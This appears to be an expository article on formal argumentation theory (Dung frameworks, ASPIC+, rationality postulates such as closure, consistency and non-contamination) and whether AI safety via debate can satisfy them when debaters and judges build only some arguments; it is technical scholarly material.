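# Whether AI debate can meet the rationality postulates of argumentation theory when debaters have limited resources

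## Argumentation frameworks and AI debate

Formal argumentation theory, a branch of logic and artificial intelligence, studies what a reasoner should conclude when the available arguments conflict and when new information can overturn earlier conclusions. Researchers have applied it to legal reasoning, medicine and negotiation between software agents. In AI debate, a newer idea from AI safety, two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a human, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. Its proponents hope that debate would let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided.

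### Dung's frameworks

Most of the field builds on Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung set aside what arguments contain and kept only their conflicts. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a record of which defeats which. (Dung's own word was "attacks"; later writers use that for any conflict and keep "defeats" for a conflict that succeeds.)

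Here is a small case, adapted from a tutorial by Modgil and Prakken, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. Mary went jogging in London and wants to know where John was that morning. She has three arguments:

- A: John was in Holland Park, because I saw him there.
- B: John was not in Holland Park, because Jan says he met him in Amsterdam at about that time.
- C: Jan's word does not count here, because Jan is John's friend and John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning.

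A and B contradict each other, and for now neither is stronger, so each defeats the other. C defeats B. Nothing defeats C.

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member defeats itself or another member. So {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not, because B defeats A. A set defends an argument if its members defeat all of that argument's defeaters. {C} defends A because C defeats B, A's only defeater. In the university course reader *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) uses the term reinstatement for this effect, in which C restores an argument that B had defeated.

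An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members. The Mary example has four: the empty set, {A}, {C} and {A, C}. The set {A} is admissible because A defeats B in return, while {B} is not because B does not defeat C. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends, and the only one here is {A, C}. C has no defeaters, so every set defends it, even the empty set. Every complete extension must therefore contain C, and it must also contain A because C defends A by defeating B.

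A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. In a finite framework, we can build the grounded extension by admitting the arguments that have no defeaters, then those that the admitted ones defend, and so on until a round adds nothing. Mary admits C in the first round and A in the second, so her grounded extension is {A, C}, which is also her only preferred extension.

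They come apart if she thinks of a fourth argument:

- D: Jan's word does count, because he and John fell out years ago.

Suppose C and D defeat each other. Every argument now has a defeater, so the bottom-up procedure has no undefeated argument to start from and the grounded extension is empty. There are three preferred extensions: {A, C}, {A, D} and {B, D}. A sceptical reasoner, in Dung's terms, accepts nothing about John's whereabouts. A credulous one may accept any of the three extensions, including the one in which John was not in the park.

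### Building arguments with ASPIC+

None of this shows Mary where arguments come from or why one defeats another. ASPIC+, a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, explains both. As Modgil and Prakken present it, the user supplies a logical language, premises and two kinds of inference rule. Strict rules are deductive and have no exceptions. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. Defeasible rules, such as the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth, hold only by default. Strict rules can also come from practical constraints. Caminada (2017), in *Rationality Postulates*, gives the example of a budget under which anyone who buys products X and Y cannot also buy Z.

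An argument is then either a single premise or the result of applying a rule to the conclusions of arguments already built. It therefore has sub-arguments, and an opponent can attack any of them in three ways. The opponent can undermine an argument by denying any premise except an axiom, or rebut it by denying the conclusion of a defeasible step, as B does to A. The opponent can also undercut it by accepting the premises and leaving the conclusion open, but denying that the defeasible rule applies in this case, as C does to B. Nobody can directly attack a strict step or its conclusion, because if the premises of a deduction are true, its conclusion is too. Anyone who doubts that John was in London therefore has to find fault with something earlier, such as the sighting in the park.

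ASPIC+ lets the user rank arguments by any preference, and the ranking determines which attacks succeed. An argument X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines Y at some sub-argument Y′ and X is not strictly weaker than Y′. If Mary trusts her eyes more than hearsay, B's attack on A fails, but A's attack on B still succeeds. C's attack on B succeeds under any ranking because it is an undercut. The arguments and defeats together form a Dung framework, so Dung's definitions apply to them.

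The method used to rank arguments can reverse a verdict. Modgil and Prakken give the example of a professor who snores in the library. One argument is that snoring is misbehaviour and the library may turn away people who misbehave; the other is that professors have a right of access. Suppose the rule about turning people away is the strongest, the rule about professors comes next, and the rule that snoring is misbehaviour is the weakest. If we compare only the last defeasible rule in each argument, the professor has to leave. If we judge each argument by its weakest element, and the evidence of snoring is also the shakier premise, the professor stays. Some writers think the first method suits legal rules. The second seems better for factual rules, as Modgil and Prakken show with a case that has the same structure. A man was probably born in Scotland, so he is probably Scottish and therefore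 probably likes whisky, but he is also a fitness enthusiast, which suggests he doesn't. Doubt about the early steps should weaken the conclusion that he likes whisky.

### The debate game

People can train an AI system by rating its answers only if they can tell good answers from bad. For tasks where this is too difficult, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most useful true things.

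Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Neither lists every consideration, and an agent who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. A debate follows a single path down that tree, and the hope is that two strong opponents will choose a path whose outcome reflects the whole tree. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter to be tested in each setting.

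Their theoretical support is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one agent proposes a solution and the judge only has to check it, the judge can answer the problems in the class NP. Debate adds an opponent, and Alice wins a two-step debate if there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with her. Each further step adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,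 however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a short exchange can settle a large question. Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which also gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, and Alice splits it in the same way. After about thirty rounds, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do a little addition and one primality test, but Bob has to know in every round which half has a false count.

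The theorem is idealised because it gives the agents unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never wrong. Irving and colleagues say it is only an analogy. The one experiment in their paper is a toy, but its results are encouraging. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and evidence in most real disputes is easier to falsify.

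### What runs out

"Limited resources" can mean several things, but in argumentation theory the scarce resource is the arguments themselves. D'Agostino and Modgil point out in *Classical Logic, Argument and Dialectic* that standard accounts based on classical logic tacitly assume a reasoner who builds every argument the premises allow and checks that each argument's premises are consistent and that none is superfluous. No real agent can do this, even in simple propositional logic. An agent has only a partial framework, containing the arguments it has built. Prakken notes that Dung's definitions apply unchanged to such a framework, but applying them does not reveal whether arguments are missing. For example, Mary accepts {A, C} and believes that John was in the park if she never thinks of D, but her grounded extension is empty if she does.

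Debate theorists count computation instead. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of the theory, which models the human judge as a judgment oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to each small question. The debaters are algorithms that may consult the oracle. One debater splits a claim into q sub-claims, splits those again, and so on for d levels, until each piece is small enough for the oracle. Checking every piece takes q^d questions, or 970,299 with 99 sub-claims per step and three levels.

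Reducing computing time need not reduce the number of questions to the judge, or vice versa. Li and colleagues observe that an earlier protocol could reduce the questions to one here, but the running time would still be on the order of q^d. For a human judge, the number of questions is the greater burden. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people need not judge every debate.

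The rules also fix the length of the debate in advance. A cap on the number and size of statements can shut out an argument that a debater has already found, while too little computation means that the debater never finds it. In the worst case, neither side can locate the error in a flawed argument, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both shortages leave the argumentation framework with arguments missing. A judge who can ask only a few questions poses a different problem, because all the arguments are present but some of their steps go unchecked.

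### Two literatures

Few papers connect argumentation frameworks with AI debate. An early one is Modgil's position paper *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, which proposes argument-based dialogue between people and AI systems as a way to keep AI in line with human values. Modgil doubts that a machine can learn values just by watching and questioning people, since people often behave badly and are often unsure what is right. He wants people and AI systems to argue through hard cases, using ASPIC+ as the basis. Each party argues from its own beliefs and from a public store of what both have asserted so far.

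Results of this kind, similar to the PSPACE theorem, already existed for some dialogue systems. In these systems, a claim wins the dialogue exactly when the framework built from the public store justifies it, provided that the participants "play logically perfectly" and put forward every argument that the store supports and the rules allow. These results require exhaustive play, whereas the theorem of Irving and colleagues requires optimal play. Modgil also saw the difficulty with this requirement, writing that proofs that argumentation behaves rationally assume unbounded resources, which real agents lack.

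But his dialogues are not AI debate, because they have no weaker judge and no zero-sum reward, and the parties are supposed to share an interest in the right answer. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) moved further from AI debate in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, urging a shift from persuasion to joint inquiry between people and language models. Two papers on debate among language models, *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) and *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), discuss Dung and ASPIC+ as background. Researchers working on the mathematical theory of debate have largely ignored argumentation theory. Irving and colleagues cite none of it, and the survey of related work by Li and colleagues, eight years later, covers complexity theory and experiments with language models.

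The two bodies of proof have developed largely separately and establish different things. Debate theorists prove that the right side wins a given debate under stated assumptions about the debaters and the judge, while argumentation theorists prove that accepted conclusions fit together. Suppose a laboratory runs one debate protocol, on a fixed budget, over many claims and collects all the winners into a "verdict set". Argumentation theory's rationality postulates would require that the winners not contradict one another, that whatever follows deductively from them also win, and that irrelevant material change nothing. No one appears to have proved or tested whether an AI debate protocol's verdict set can meet these requirements when the debaters and judge can build, search and check only some of the arguments, so an answer has to be worked out from each field's published definitions.

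## What closure, consistency and non-contamination require

Argumentation theorists proposed the rationality postulates after noticing that respectable systems accepted absurd combinations of conclusions. In *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, Caminada and Amgoud (2007) found this problem in ASPIC, a predecessor of ASPIC+ that they had helped develop, and then in several rival systems. They set general conditions for the output of any system with strict and defeasible rules, rather than fixing the examples one at a time.

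### The married bachelor

Their best-known example is about a man called John. He wears something that looks like a wedding ring, and men who do that are usually married. He also often stays out late with his friends, and men who do that are usually bachelors. There are two strict rules as well: a married man has a wife, and a bachelor has none. A reasoner can build six arguments:

- R: John wears a ring.
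- L: John often stays out late.
- M: from R by default, John is married.
- B: from L by default, John is a bachelor.
- W: from M strictly, John has a wife.
- N: from B strictly, John has no wife.

In the ASPIC of the time, an argument could rebut any conclusion that rested on at least one defeasible step, so W and N defeat each other. Nothing defeats R, L, M or B, because no rule connects "married" directly with "bachelor". The grounded extension is therefore {R, L, M, B}, which supports the conclusions that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but neither that he has a wife nor that he doesn't. The ASPIC+ ban on attacking the conclusions of strict rules would, by itself, make this worse, because W and N would no longer defeat each other and the system would accept all six arguments.

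To pin down what has gone wrong, let E be an extension and Concs(E) the set of conclusions of its arguments. For any set of statements P, let Cl(P) be P together with everything that follows from it by the strict rules, however many steps that takes. The postulates are then:

- Closure under sub-arguments: if E contains an argument, E also contains all its sub-arguments.
- Closure under strict rules: Concs(E) = Cl(Concs(E)).
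- Direct consistency: Concs(E) never contains both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: Cl(Concs(E)) never contains both a statement and its negation.

Sub-argument closure is easy to satisfy. Whatever defeats part of an argument defeats the whole, so a complete extension that defends the whole also defends the part and must contain it. The other postulates are harder to satisfy. The extension {R, L, M, B} is directly consistent, since neither "married" nor "bachelor" is formally the negation of the other. But it is not closed, because "John has a wife" is missing, and it is not indirectly consistent, because applying the strict rules to its conclusions yields both "John has a wife" and "John has no wife".

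Closure under strict rules and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency. If Concs(E) is closed, then Cl(Concs(E)) is Concs(E), and direct consistency means that this set contains no contradiction. Indirect consistency also implies direct consistency, because Cl(P) contains P. But it does not imply closure, because a system that accepted only that John is married, and not that he has a wife, would be consistent in both senses but not closed.

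Caminada and Amgoud apply closure and the two kinds of consistency to each extension and to the sceptical output, which is the set of statements with a supporting argument in every extension. They prove that the sceptical output satisfies all three postulates if every extension does. Pooling the conclusions of different extensions can still produce an inconsistent set, since two extensions can each be consistent and yet contradict each other.

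Some rival systems avoided the married bachelor problem by widening the definition of conflict. In Prakken and Sartor's system, two arguments conflicted if strict rules led from them to opposite conclusions. This definition covers the conflict between M and B, but not a case in which b and e are each plausible, c is a fact, and b and e together strictly imply that c is false. García and Simari's system handled that case but missed a conflict that arose only when four defeasible conclusions were combined. A system that compares arguments only in pairs cannot detect a conflict that requires a larger group.

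### What ASPIC+ demands

Caminada and Amgoud's remedy is to add the transpositions of every strict rule. A transposition swaps the rule's conclusion with one of its premises and negates both. For example, if every married man has a wife, then a man without a wife is not married. The rule "φ₁, …, φₙ, therefore ψ" has n transpositions, one for each premise φᵢ, in which ¬ψ replaces φᵢ and the conclusion is ¬φᵢ. Adding them all takes little computation.

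With the transposed rules, W extends to an argument for "John is not a bachelor", which defeats B, and N extends to an argument for "John is not married", which defeats M. Under the ASPIC+ rules for attacks, the grounded extension shrinks to {R, L}. There are two preferred extensions. In one, John is married and has a wife, and in the other, he is a bachelor and has none.

Modgil and Prakken generalised this approach in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), first published in 2013. ASPIC+ satisfies closure and both kinds of consistency for every complete extension, and so for grounded and preferred ones, under these conditions:

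- The strict rules are closed under transposition or under contraposition. Contraposition is slightly more general: whenever strict rules lead from some statements to c, they also lead from ¬c and all but one of those statements to the negation of the one left out.
- The axioms and strict rules do not contradict themselves.
- Attacks aim only at fallible parts, which are ordinary premises and defeasible steps.
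- The ranking of arguments is "reasonable".

Roughly, a ranking is reasonable if an argument with no fallible parts is never the weaker one, adding strict steps to an argument does not change its strength, and no group of arguments exists in which each member is stronger than all the others combined. Without the last condition, the system could accept inconsistent conclusions. For example, if there is one argument for p, one for q and one for "not both p and q", any two of them together refute the third. If each is stronger than the other two combined, all the refutations fail and the system accepts all three. Heyninck and Straßer (2019), in *A Fully Rational Argumentation System for Preordered Defeasible Rules*, constructed a case in which a plausible-looking ranking method has this effect. The weakest-link and last-link methods are reasonable, at least in their standard forms.

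The proof of closure relies on the ban on attacking strict steps. Suppose an extension contains arguments for all the premises of a strict rule. Applying the rule gives a longer argument whose last step cannot be attacked, so anything that defeats it must attack one of the arguments already in the extension. A complete extension defends its members, so it also defends the longer argument and must contain it.

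Consistency needs transposition as well. Suppose a complete extension contained an argument X for c and an argument Y for ¬c. The strict rules are consistent, so at least one of the two, say X, has a defeasible step. Take the defeasible step nearest to X's conclusion and call its result e. Only strict steps lead from e to c, so transposition lets us run them backwards, from ¬c and the other statements that X used along the way to ¬e. Call this new argument Z. It defeats X at e, so the extension must contain some argument that defeats Z. But every fallible part of Z comes from X or Y, which means that this argument also defeats X or Y, and no extension contains an argument that defeats a fellow member. (If arguments differ in strength, Z may be too weak to defeat X, and this is where the ranking has to be reasonable.)

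### Restricted and unrestricted rebuttal

Theorists call the ban on attacking strict conclusions restricted rebuttal. Unrestricted rebuttal, which the original treatment of the married bachelor used, allows an argument to attack any conclusion that rests on at least one defeasible step.

Caminada argues that the ban distorts ordinary discussion. Suppose one person says that a colleague will go to two conferences this year because each has accepted a paper of his. Another objects that his £1,000 budget covers only one trip abroad. The objection is good, but restricted rebuttal doesn't let her directly deny that he will attend both, because that conclusion follows strictly from the two separate predictions. She has to claim that he will miss a particular conference because he will be at the other, even though she doesn't know which one he will miss. The debates of Irving and colleagues can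 impose the same burden. In the prime-counting example, Bob cannot just reject Alice's total but has to pick a half.

Unrestricted rebuttal lets the objector state her objection directly, but it can make the accepted conclusions inconsistent again. In Caminada's example, three friends each want to ride a tandem with two seats, so any two riders strictly exclude the third. Restricted rebuttal gives three preferred extensions, each with a different pair on the tandem. Unrestricted rebuttal adds a fourth, with all three friends on it. The argument that two of them are riding, so the third is not, still attacks the third friend's claim to a seat. But that claim can now attack the argument in return by denying its conclusion, and the three claims together defend against every attack. The grounded extension avoids this inconsistency. It excludes arguments that are defended only in a circle, so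 it accepts none of the three claims.

Even without transposition, restricted rebuttal gives closure and unrestricted rebuttal gives direct consistency. Direct consistency holds because, under unrestricted rebuttal, at least one of two arguments with opposite conclusions attacks the other unless both are purely strict. With transposition, restricted rebuttal satisfies closure and both direct and indirect consistency for every complete extension. Unrestricted rebuttal does so only for the grounded extension, and the known proofs require either no preferences or a ranking that compares every pair of rules.

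Caminada finds neither option satisfying, because restricted rebuttal is unnatural in dialogue and unrestricted rebuttal tends to yield very sceptical results. Heyninck and Straßer favour unrestricted rebuttal, at least in some settings, and cite empirical research suggesting that people find it more intuitive.

### Contamination

The remaining postulates deal with irrelevant material. Suppose a reasoner has a single fallible premise s, "it will rain tomorrow", takes its strict rules from classical logic and has no preferences. Nothing defeats the argument for s, so the grounded extension contains it. Now add the unrelated base {p, ¬p}, where p is "this coffee contains sugar". Four arguments matter:

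- S: s.
- P: p.
- Q: ¬p.
- F: from P and Q strictly, ¬s.

F is valid because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. P and Q defeat each other, and each defeats F by denying one of its premises. F defeats S, but S cannot defeat F because F reaches its conclusion by a strict step. All four arguments have defeaters and no undefeated argument defends them, so the grounded extension contains none of them, and a disagreement about coffee has prevented the weather forecast from being accepted.

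Caminada, in *Contamination in Formal Argumentation Systems* (2005), described a case of this kind and proposed that no two arguments that rebut each other should be able to combine into one that blocks an arbitrary third. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne gave more general definitions in 2012. Call two bodies of information disjoint if they share no atomic statements. A system satisfies non-interference if, for any disjoint T₁ and T₂,

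Cn(T₁)|₁ = Cn(T₁ ∪ T₂)|₁

where Cn(T) collects the conclusions of each extension that T gives rise to, and the mark |₁ means that we discard every conclusion with an atom from outside T₁. In the coffee example, T₁ is {s} and T₂ is {p, ¬p}. The left side contains s and the right side does not.

Crash resistance rules out a more extreme failure. A body of information T is contaminating if Cn(T ∪ T′) = Cn(T) for every disjoint T′, so that adding unrelated information to T changes nothing. A system is crash-resistant if no T is contaminating, leaving aside any T that uses the whole vocabulary. Stable extensions, which must defeat every argument outside them, are prone to this failure. If a witness says that he is unreliable, his testimony leads to an argument that undercuts itself, and when nothing else defeats that argument, no stable extension exists. Adding unrelated information then leaves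 the output empty.

Non-interference implies crash resistance in any non-trivial system, meaning one where different information about the same subject can lead to different conclusions. Suppose T were contaminating, and T₁ and T₂ led to different conclusions about a subject unrelated to T. Adding T to either of them would give the same output as T alone. But by non-interference, adding T doesn't change what follows from T₁ or T₂ about their own subject, so their conclusions would have to be the same, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

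The ASPIC+ conditions do not prevent contamination. The coffee example meets all of them, because classical logic is closed under contraposition, the premises are not axioms, F attacks a fallible premise, and having no preferences counts as reasonable. Its grounded extension is closed and consistent but no longer contains the forecast. Modgil and Prakken left non-interference and crash resistance for future study.

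Some obvious repairs fail. Banning strict rules with contradictory premises does not help, because ¬s can still be derived in two steps: p implies "p or not s", and this together with ¬p implies ¬s. Switching to preferred extensions restores the forecast here, since each extension accepts either p or ¬p, and an argument for either one defeats F. But this repair fails if p and ¬p come from two witnesses who also both say that they are unreliable. These admissions undercut everything the witnesses say, including the admissions themselves. No admissible set can then contain an argument that defeats F, so the forecast is missing from every preferred extension too. Caminada gives the example of a robot that stops reasoning because two people have told it such things.

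That counterexample depends on undercuts. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Heyninck and Straßer that ASPIC+ satisfies non-interference if it has no undercuts and ranks every pair of rules. The proof cannot apply to the grounded extension, because there the coffee quarrel violates non-interference without undercuts or differences in strength. Another solution is to write a few strict rules by hand and close them under transposition only. F then never arises unless somebody writes a rule that permits it, but the reasoner loses much of classical logic.

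### Systems that satisfy all five postulates

Leaving aside sub-argument closure, five postulates must hold at once. Wu and Podlaszewski achieved this in 2015 by deleting inconsistent arguments before computing any extensions. An argument is inconsistent if its conclusion and those of its sub-arguments contradict one another, so F is deleted and S is accepted again.

Deleting arguments is risky because an argument that seems troublesome may be needed to keep the output closed. If we delete self-defeating arguments in the unreliable witness example, the system accepts that he is unreliable but not the strict consequence that his word does not count. Wu and Podlaszewski proved that deleting inconsistent arguments preserves closure as long as no rule is stronger than another, but they found that closure and consistency can fail with last-link preferences. Grooters and Prakken instead tried limiting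 the use of strict rules. Their approach allows preferences, but they could prove only weaker properties.

Heyninck and Straßer changed the definition of attack. Under their generalised rebuttal, an argument can attack another by concluding that some of the statements the other relies on cannot all be true. The objector can now say "not both conferences". An argument that "p and ¬p are not both true" also now defeats F. Its conclusion is a truth of logic, so it needs no premises and has no defeaters, and it therefore enters the grounded extension in the first round.

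Preferences between rules were harder to handle. Suppose the rule that supports ¬p is stronger than the rule that supports p, and an unrelated rule that supports s is not ranked against either. A reasoner can combine p and s into a longer argument for p. Under the weakest-link method, this longer argument is not comparable with the argument for ¬p, so it no longer counts as weaker and defeats the argument for ¬p, which the shorter argument for p could not do. Heyninck and Straßer prevent this by requiring, among other things, that adding defeasible steps never improves an argument's standing.

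Cramer and Friese's system, published in April 2026, combines generalised rebuttal with a record of support. When a strict step leads from a group of arguments to another argument, the group supports that argument. The system labels every argument "in", "out" or "undecided". If all the members of a supporting group are in, the argument they support must also be in, which enforces closure directly. If the supported argument is out and all but one of its supporters are in, the remaining supporter must be out, unless it is stronger than one of the others. In the tandem example, the three friends' claims jointly support "all three will ride", which the two-seat limit defeats. If the claims are equally strong, accepting two of them forces the third out, so no preferred extension contains all three.

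Cramer and Bhadra introduced the idea of recording support in *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020). Their system had no preferences, and they did not address non-contamination. Cramer and Friese found an error in the proof of closure, which did not cover strict rules without premises.

| System | Rebuttal | Extensions covered | Preferences | Undercuts | Postulates proved |
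|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ (Modgil and Prakken) | Restricted | All complete | Partial, if reasonable | Yes | Closure and both kinds of consistency |
| Wu and Podlaszewski | Restricted | All complete | None | Yes | All five |
| Heyninck and Straßer | Generalised | Grounded only | Partial, with constraints | No | All five |
| Cramer and Friese | Generalised | A version of preferred | Total, weakest link | Yes | All five |

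Cramer and Friese's system is the newest and most comprehensive, but its total ranking is a drawback. Heyninck and Straßer give the example of a Christian soldier who ranks a general's orders above a captain's but cannot rank either against a priest's. Cramer and Friese's system would require him to rank all three. It also needs the support relation in addition to Dung's framework, and it is not yet known whether its grounded version satisfies non-interference and crash resistance.

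All of these proofs assume that the framework contains every argument the rules allow. When the strict rules come from classical logic, a single premise yields infinitely many arguments, and Cramer and Friese need Zorn's lemma, a principle about infinite collections, to show that a preferred extension always exists. Caminada and Amgoud deny that closure requires a reasoner to have already drawn every conclusion, because a program can build only the arguments needed to answer a question once it is asked. But the program's answer is guaranteed to match the full framework's only if it finds every relevant counterargument, and these may include arguments that nobody has put forward, like Z in the consistency proof.

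## How leaving arguments out breaks the guarantees

The proofs of closure and consistency assume the full framework, which no person or program can build if the strict rules come from classical logic. There are too many arguments, and the computation needed to check them is also a problem.

### The cost of building and checking arguments

Most of the infinitely many arguments that classical logic allows serve no purpose, such as the step from "Tom is at the office" to "Tom is at the office or it is raining". D'Agostino and Modgil note that if attacks can target only premises, a reasoner needs just one argument for each premise, plus every argument that denies a premise. But n premises can combine in 2ⁿ ways, so thirty premises give about a billion combinations to try.

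The reasoner has to work out what each combination entails. In first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some", no program can do this in every case. In propositional logic, a program can check every assignment of true or false to the atomic statements, but the number of assignments doubles with each added statement, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

Standard accounts also require an argument's premises to be consistent and all necessary for the conclusion. *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (Creignou, Egly and Schmidt, 2013) shows that checking a given argument in propositional logic is DP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that combines one NP question with one question from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The coNP question is whether the premises entail the conclusion, and the NP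 question is whether they are consistent and each is needed. To show that a premise is needed, it is enough to find one case in which the other premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Finding an argument is harder than checking one. Deciding whether any argument for a claim exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with P and NP. The question has the form "is there a consistent set of premises such that, in every case where they are true, the claim is true?" This is the same "there is" followed by "for every" as in the two-step debate of Irving and colleagues. (D'Agostino and Modgil place the minimality check in the second level too, but the DP result is a tighter bound.)

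Simpler logical languages help more with checking arguments than with finding them. For Horn formulas, which include rules such as "if a and b, then c", checking an argument takes polynomial time, but deciding whether one exists is still NP-hard. AI debate relies on a similar gap in difficulty, since strong debaters find the arguments and a weaker judge checks them.

Once a reasoner has the arguments, it still has to work out which to accept. In a finite framework, computing the grounded extension takes at most as many rounds as there are arguments. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows that infinite frameworks can be much harder, even when a program can always tell whether one argument attacks another. If some arguments have infinitely many attackers, the procedure may still be unfinished after infinitely many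 rounds. Deciding whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension is then Π¹₁-complete, which is far beyond what any algorithm can do. The problem can arise with ordinary inputs, since a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many arguments.

### A missing counterargument

D'Agostino and Modgil use three premises to show what can go wrong: p, p → q and p → ¬q. Suppose p is a colleague's guess that Tom is at the office, and q is the statement that his car is in the office car park. Tom always drives to work and parks there, which gives p → q. But the car park is closed today, which gives p → ¬q. A reasoner builds two arguments:

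- Q: from p and p → q, it follows that q.
- P: from p and p → ¬q, it follows that ¬q.

Attacks can target only premises here, so P and Q do not attack each other, although their conclusions are contradictory. Whether the reasoner can accept both depends on three further arguments, each of which uses two of the premises to deny the remaining one:

- X: from p and p → q, it follows that p → ¬q is false.
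- Y: from p and p → ¬q, it follows that p → q is false.
- Z: from p → q and p → ¬q, it follows that ¬p.

If the ranking of arguments is reasonable in Modgil and Prakken's sense, at least one of these attacks succeeds. D'Agostino and Modgil suppose that the attacks by X and Y fail. They fail, for example, if we trust the colleague's guess less than the two conditionals and use the "Elitist" ranking, under which an argument is weaker than another if one of its premises ranks below all of the other's. X and Y both rely on the guess, so each is weaker than the conditional it attacks. Z relies only on the conditionals, so it defeats p and every argument that uses p, including P and Q.

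As in the general consistency proof, no extension can then contain both P and Q, because any argument that defeats Z also defeats P or Q. The reasoner sensibly concludes that Tom is not at the office.

Suppose the reasoner never builds Z. Nothing then defeats p, P or Q, so all of them enter even the cautious grounded extension, and the reasoner accepts both that Tom's car is in the car park and that it isn't. Z is the easiest of the three to miss, because in D'Agostino and Modgil's proof system it requires more inferential capacity than X or Y. Their later paper, *A Fully Rational Account of Structured Argumentation Under Resource Bounds*, gives the same example for ASPIC+. In their view, anyone who has built both P and Q has already seen that the premises clash and should not need Z, and their repair builds on this idea.

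The same danger arises in dialogue, where one party may rely on all three premises without having drawn either conclusion about the car. To stop that party from winning, the opponent must be able to build X, Y and Z, because it cannot know in advance which attack will succeed.

### Effects on each postulate

Closure is the first postulate to fail. If the strict rules come from classical logic, every finite set of arguments violates closure as originally defined, because any accepted conclusion entails infinitely many others. Most of the missing conclusions are harmless, such as "Tom is at the office or it is raining" when "Tom is at the office" is already accepted. A missing conclusion does harm when it would have exposed a conflict.

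The car park example shows how closure and consistency interact. The table shows the grounded extension as the reasoner builds more arguments, with p ranked lowest throughout.

| Arguments built | Accepted conclusions | Directly consistent? | Indirectly consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three premises alone | p, p → q, p → ¬q | Yes | No |
| P and Q added | The same, with q and ¬q | No | No |
| X and Y added | The same, with the denials of both conditionals | No | No |
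| Z added | p → q, p → ¬q, ¬p | Yes | Yes |

At the start, the reasoner looks consistent only because it has not worked out what its premises imply, so direct consistency is weak evidence about a reasoner that draws few conclusions. Building P and Q exposes the contradiction, and only Z removes it. If P and Q could attack each other's conclusions, q and ¬q would stay out of the grounded extension, but without Z the reasoner would still accept the three incompatible premises.

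Closure and consistency fail because arguments are missing, but non-contamination can fail because a reasoner short of time skips the checks on premises and so includes arguments it should have left out. The consistency check would have excluded the argument that let a disagreement about coffee block the weather forecast.

Skipping the minimality check can cause a similar problem. Suppose a shopkeeper says that her shop is open. The lights are off, which suggests by default that it is closed, but this argument is weaker than the shopkeeper's word and does not defeat it. Now add the unrelated information that it rained in Lima, so the streets there are probably wet. Classical logic lets the reasoner infer "the lights are off" from "the streets of Lima are wet and the lights are off", and then conclude by default that the shop is closed. The premise about Lima is redundant, but including it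 creates a new argument, which the ranking may not place below the shopkeeper's word. In that case, the two arguments defeat each other and the reasoner no longer accepts that the shop is open. D'Agostino and Modgil's ASPIC+ example of contamination by redundant premises has this structure.

In classical-logic argumentation, whether a reasoner can safely drop the minimality check depends on how arguments are ranked. Dropping it is safe if adding premises to an argument never makes it stronger. The Elitist ranking meets this condition, but the Democratic ranking does not. The Democratic ranking counts an argument as weaker than another when each of its premises ranks below some premise of the other, so adding a single irrelevant premise that is not ranked against anything can stop an argument from counting as weaker.

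### More search can make a verdict worse

Under Dung's definitions, a reasoner with more time is not guaranteed to come closer to the right answer. Mary, for example, stopped accepting her own sighting of John once she thought of the argument in Jan's defence. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) studies such changes in general, comparing a framework's extensions before and after one argument is added.

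Suppose arguments form a chain in which a₂ defeats a₁, a₃ defeats a₂, and so on, with no other defeats. If the reasoner has built the first n arguments, the grounded extension contains a₁ when n is odd and excludes it when n is even. Each new argument therefore reverses the verdict on a₁, so a reasoner missing only the last argument in the chain gets a₁ wrong, while one missing the last two gets it right.

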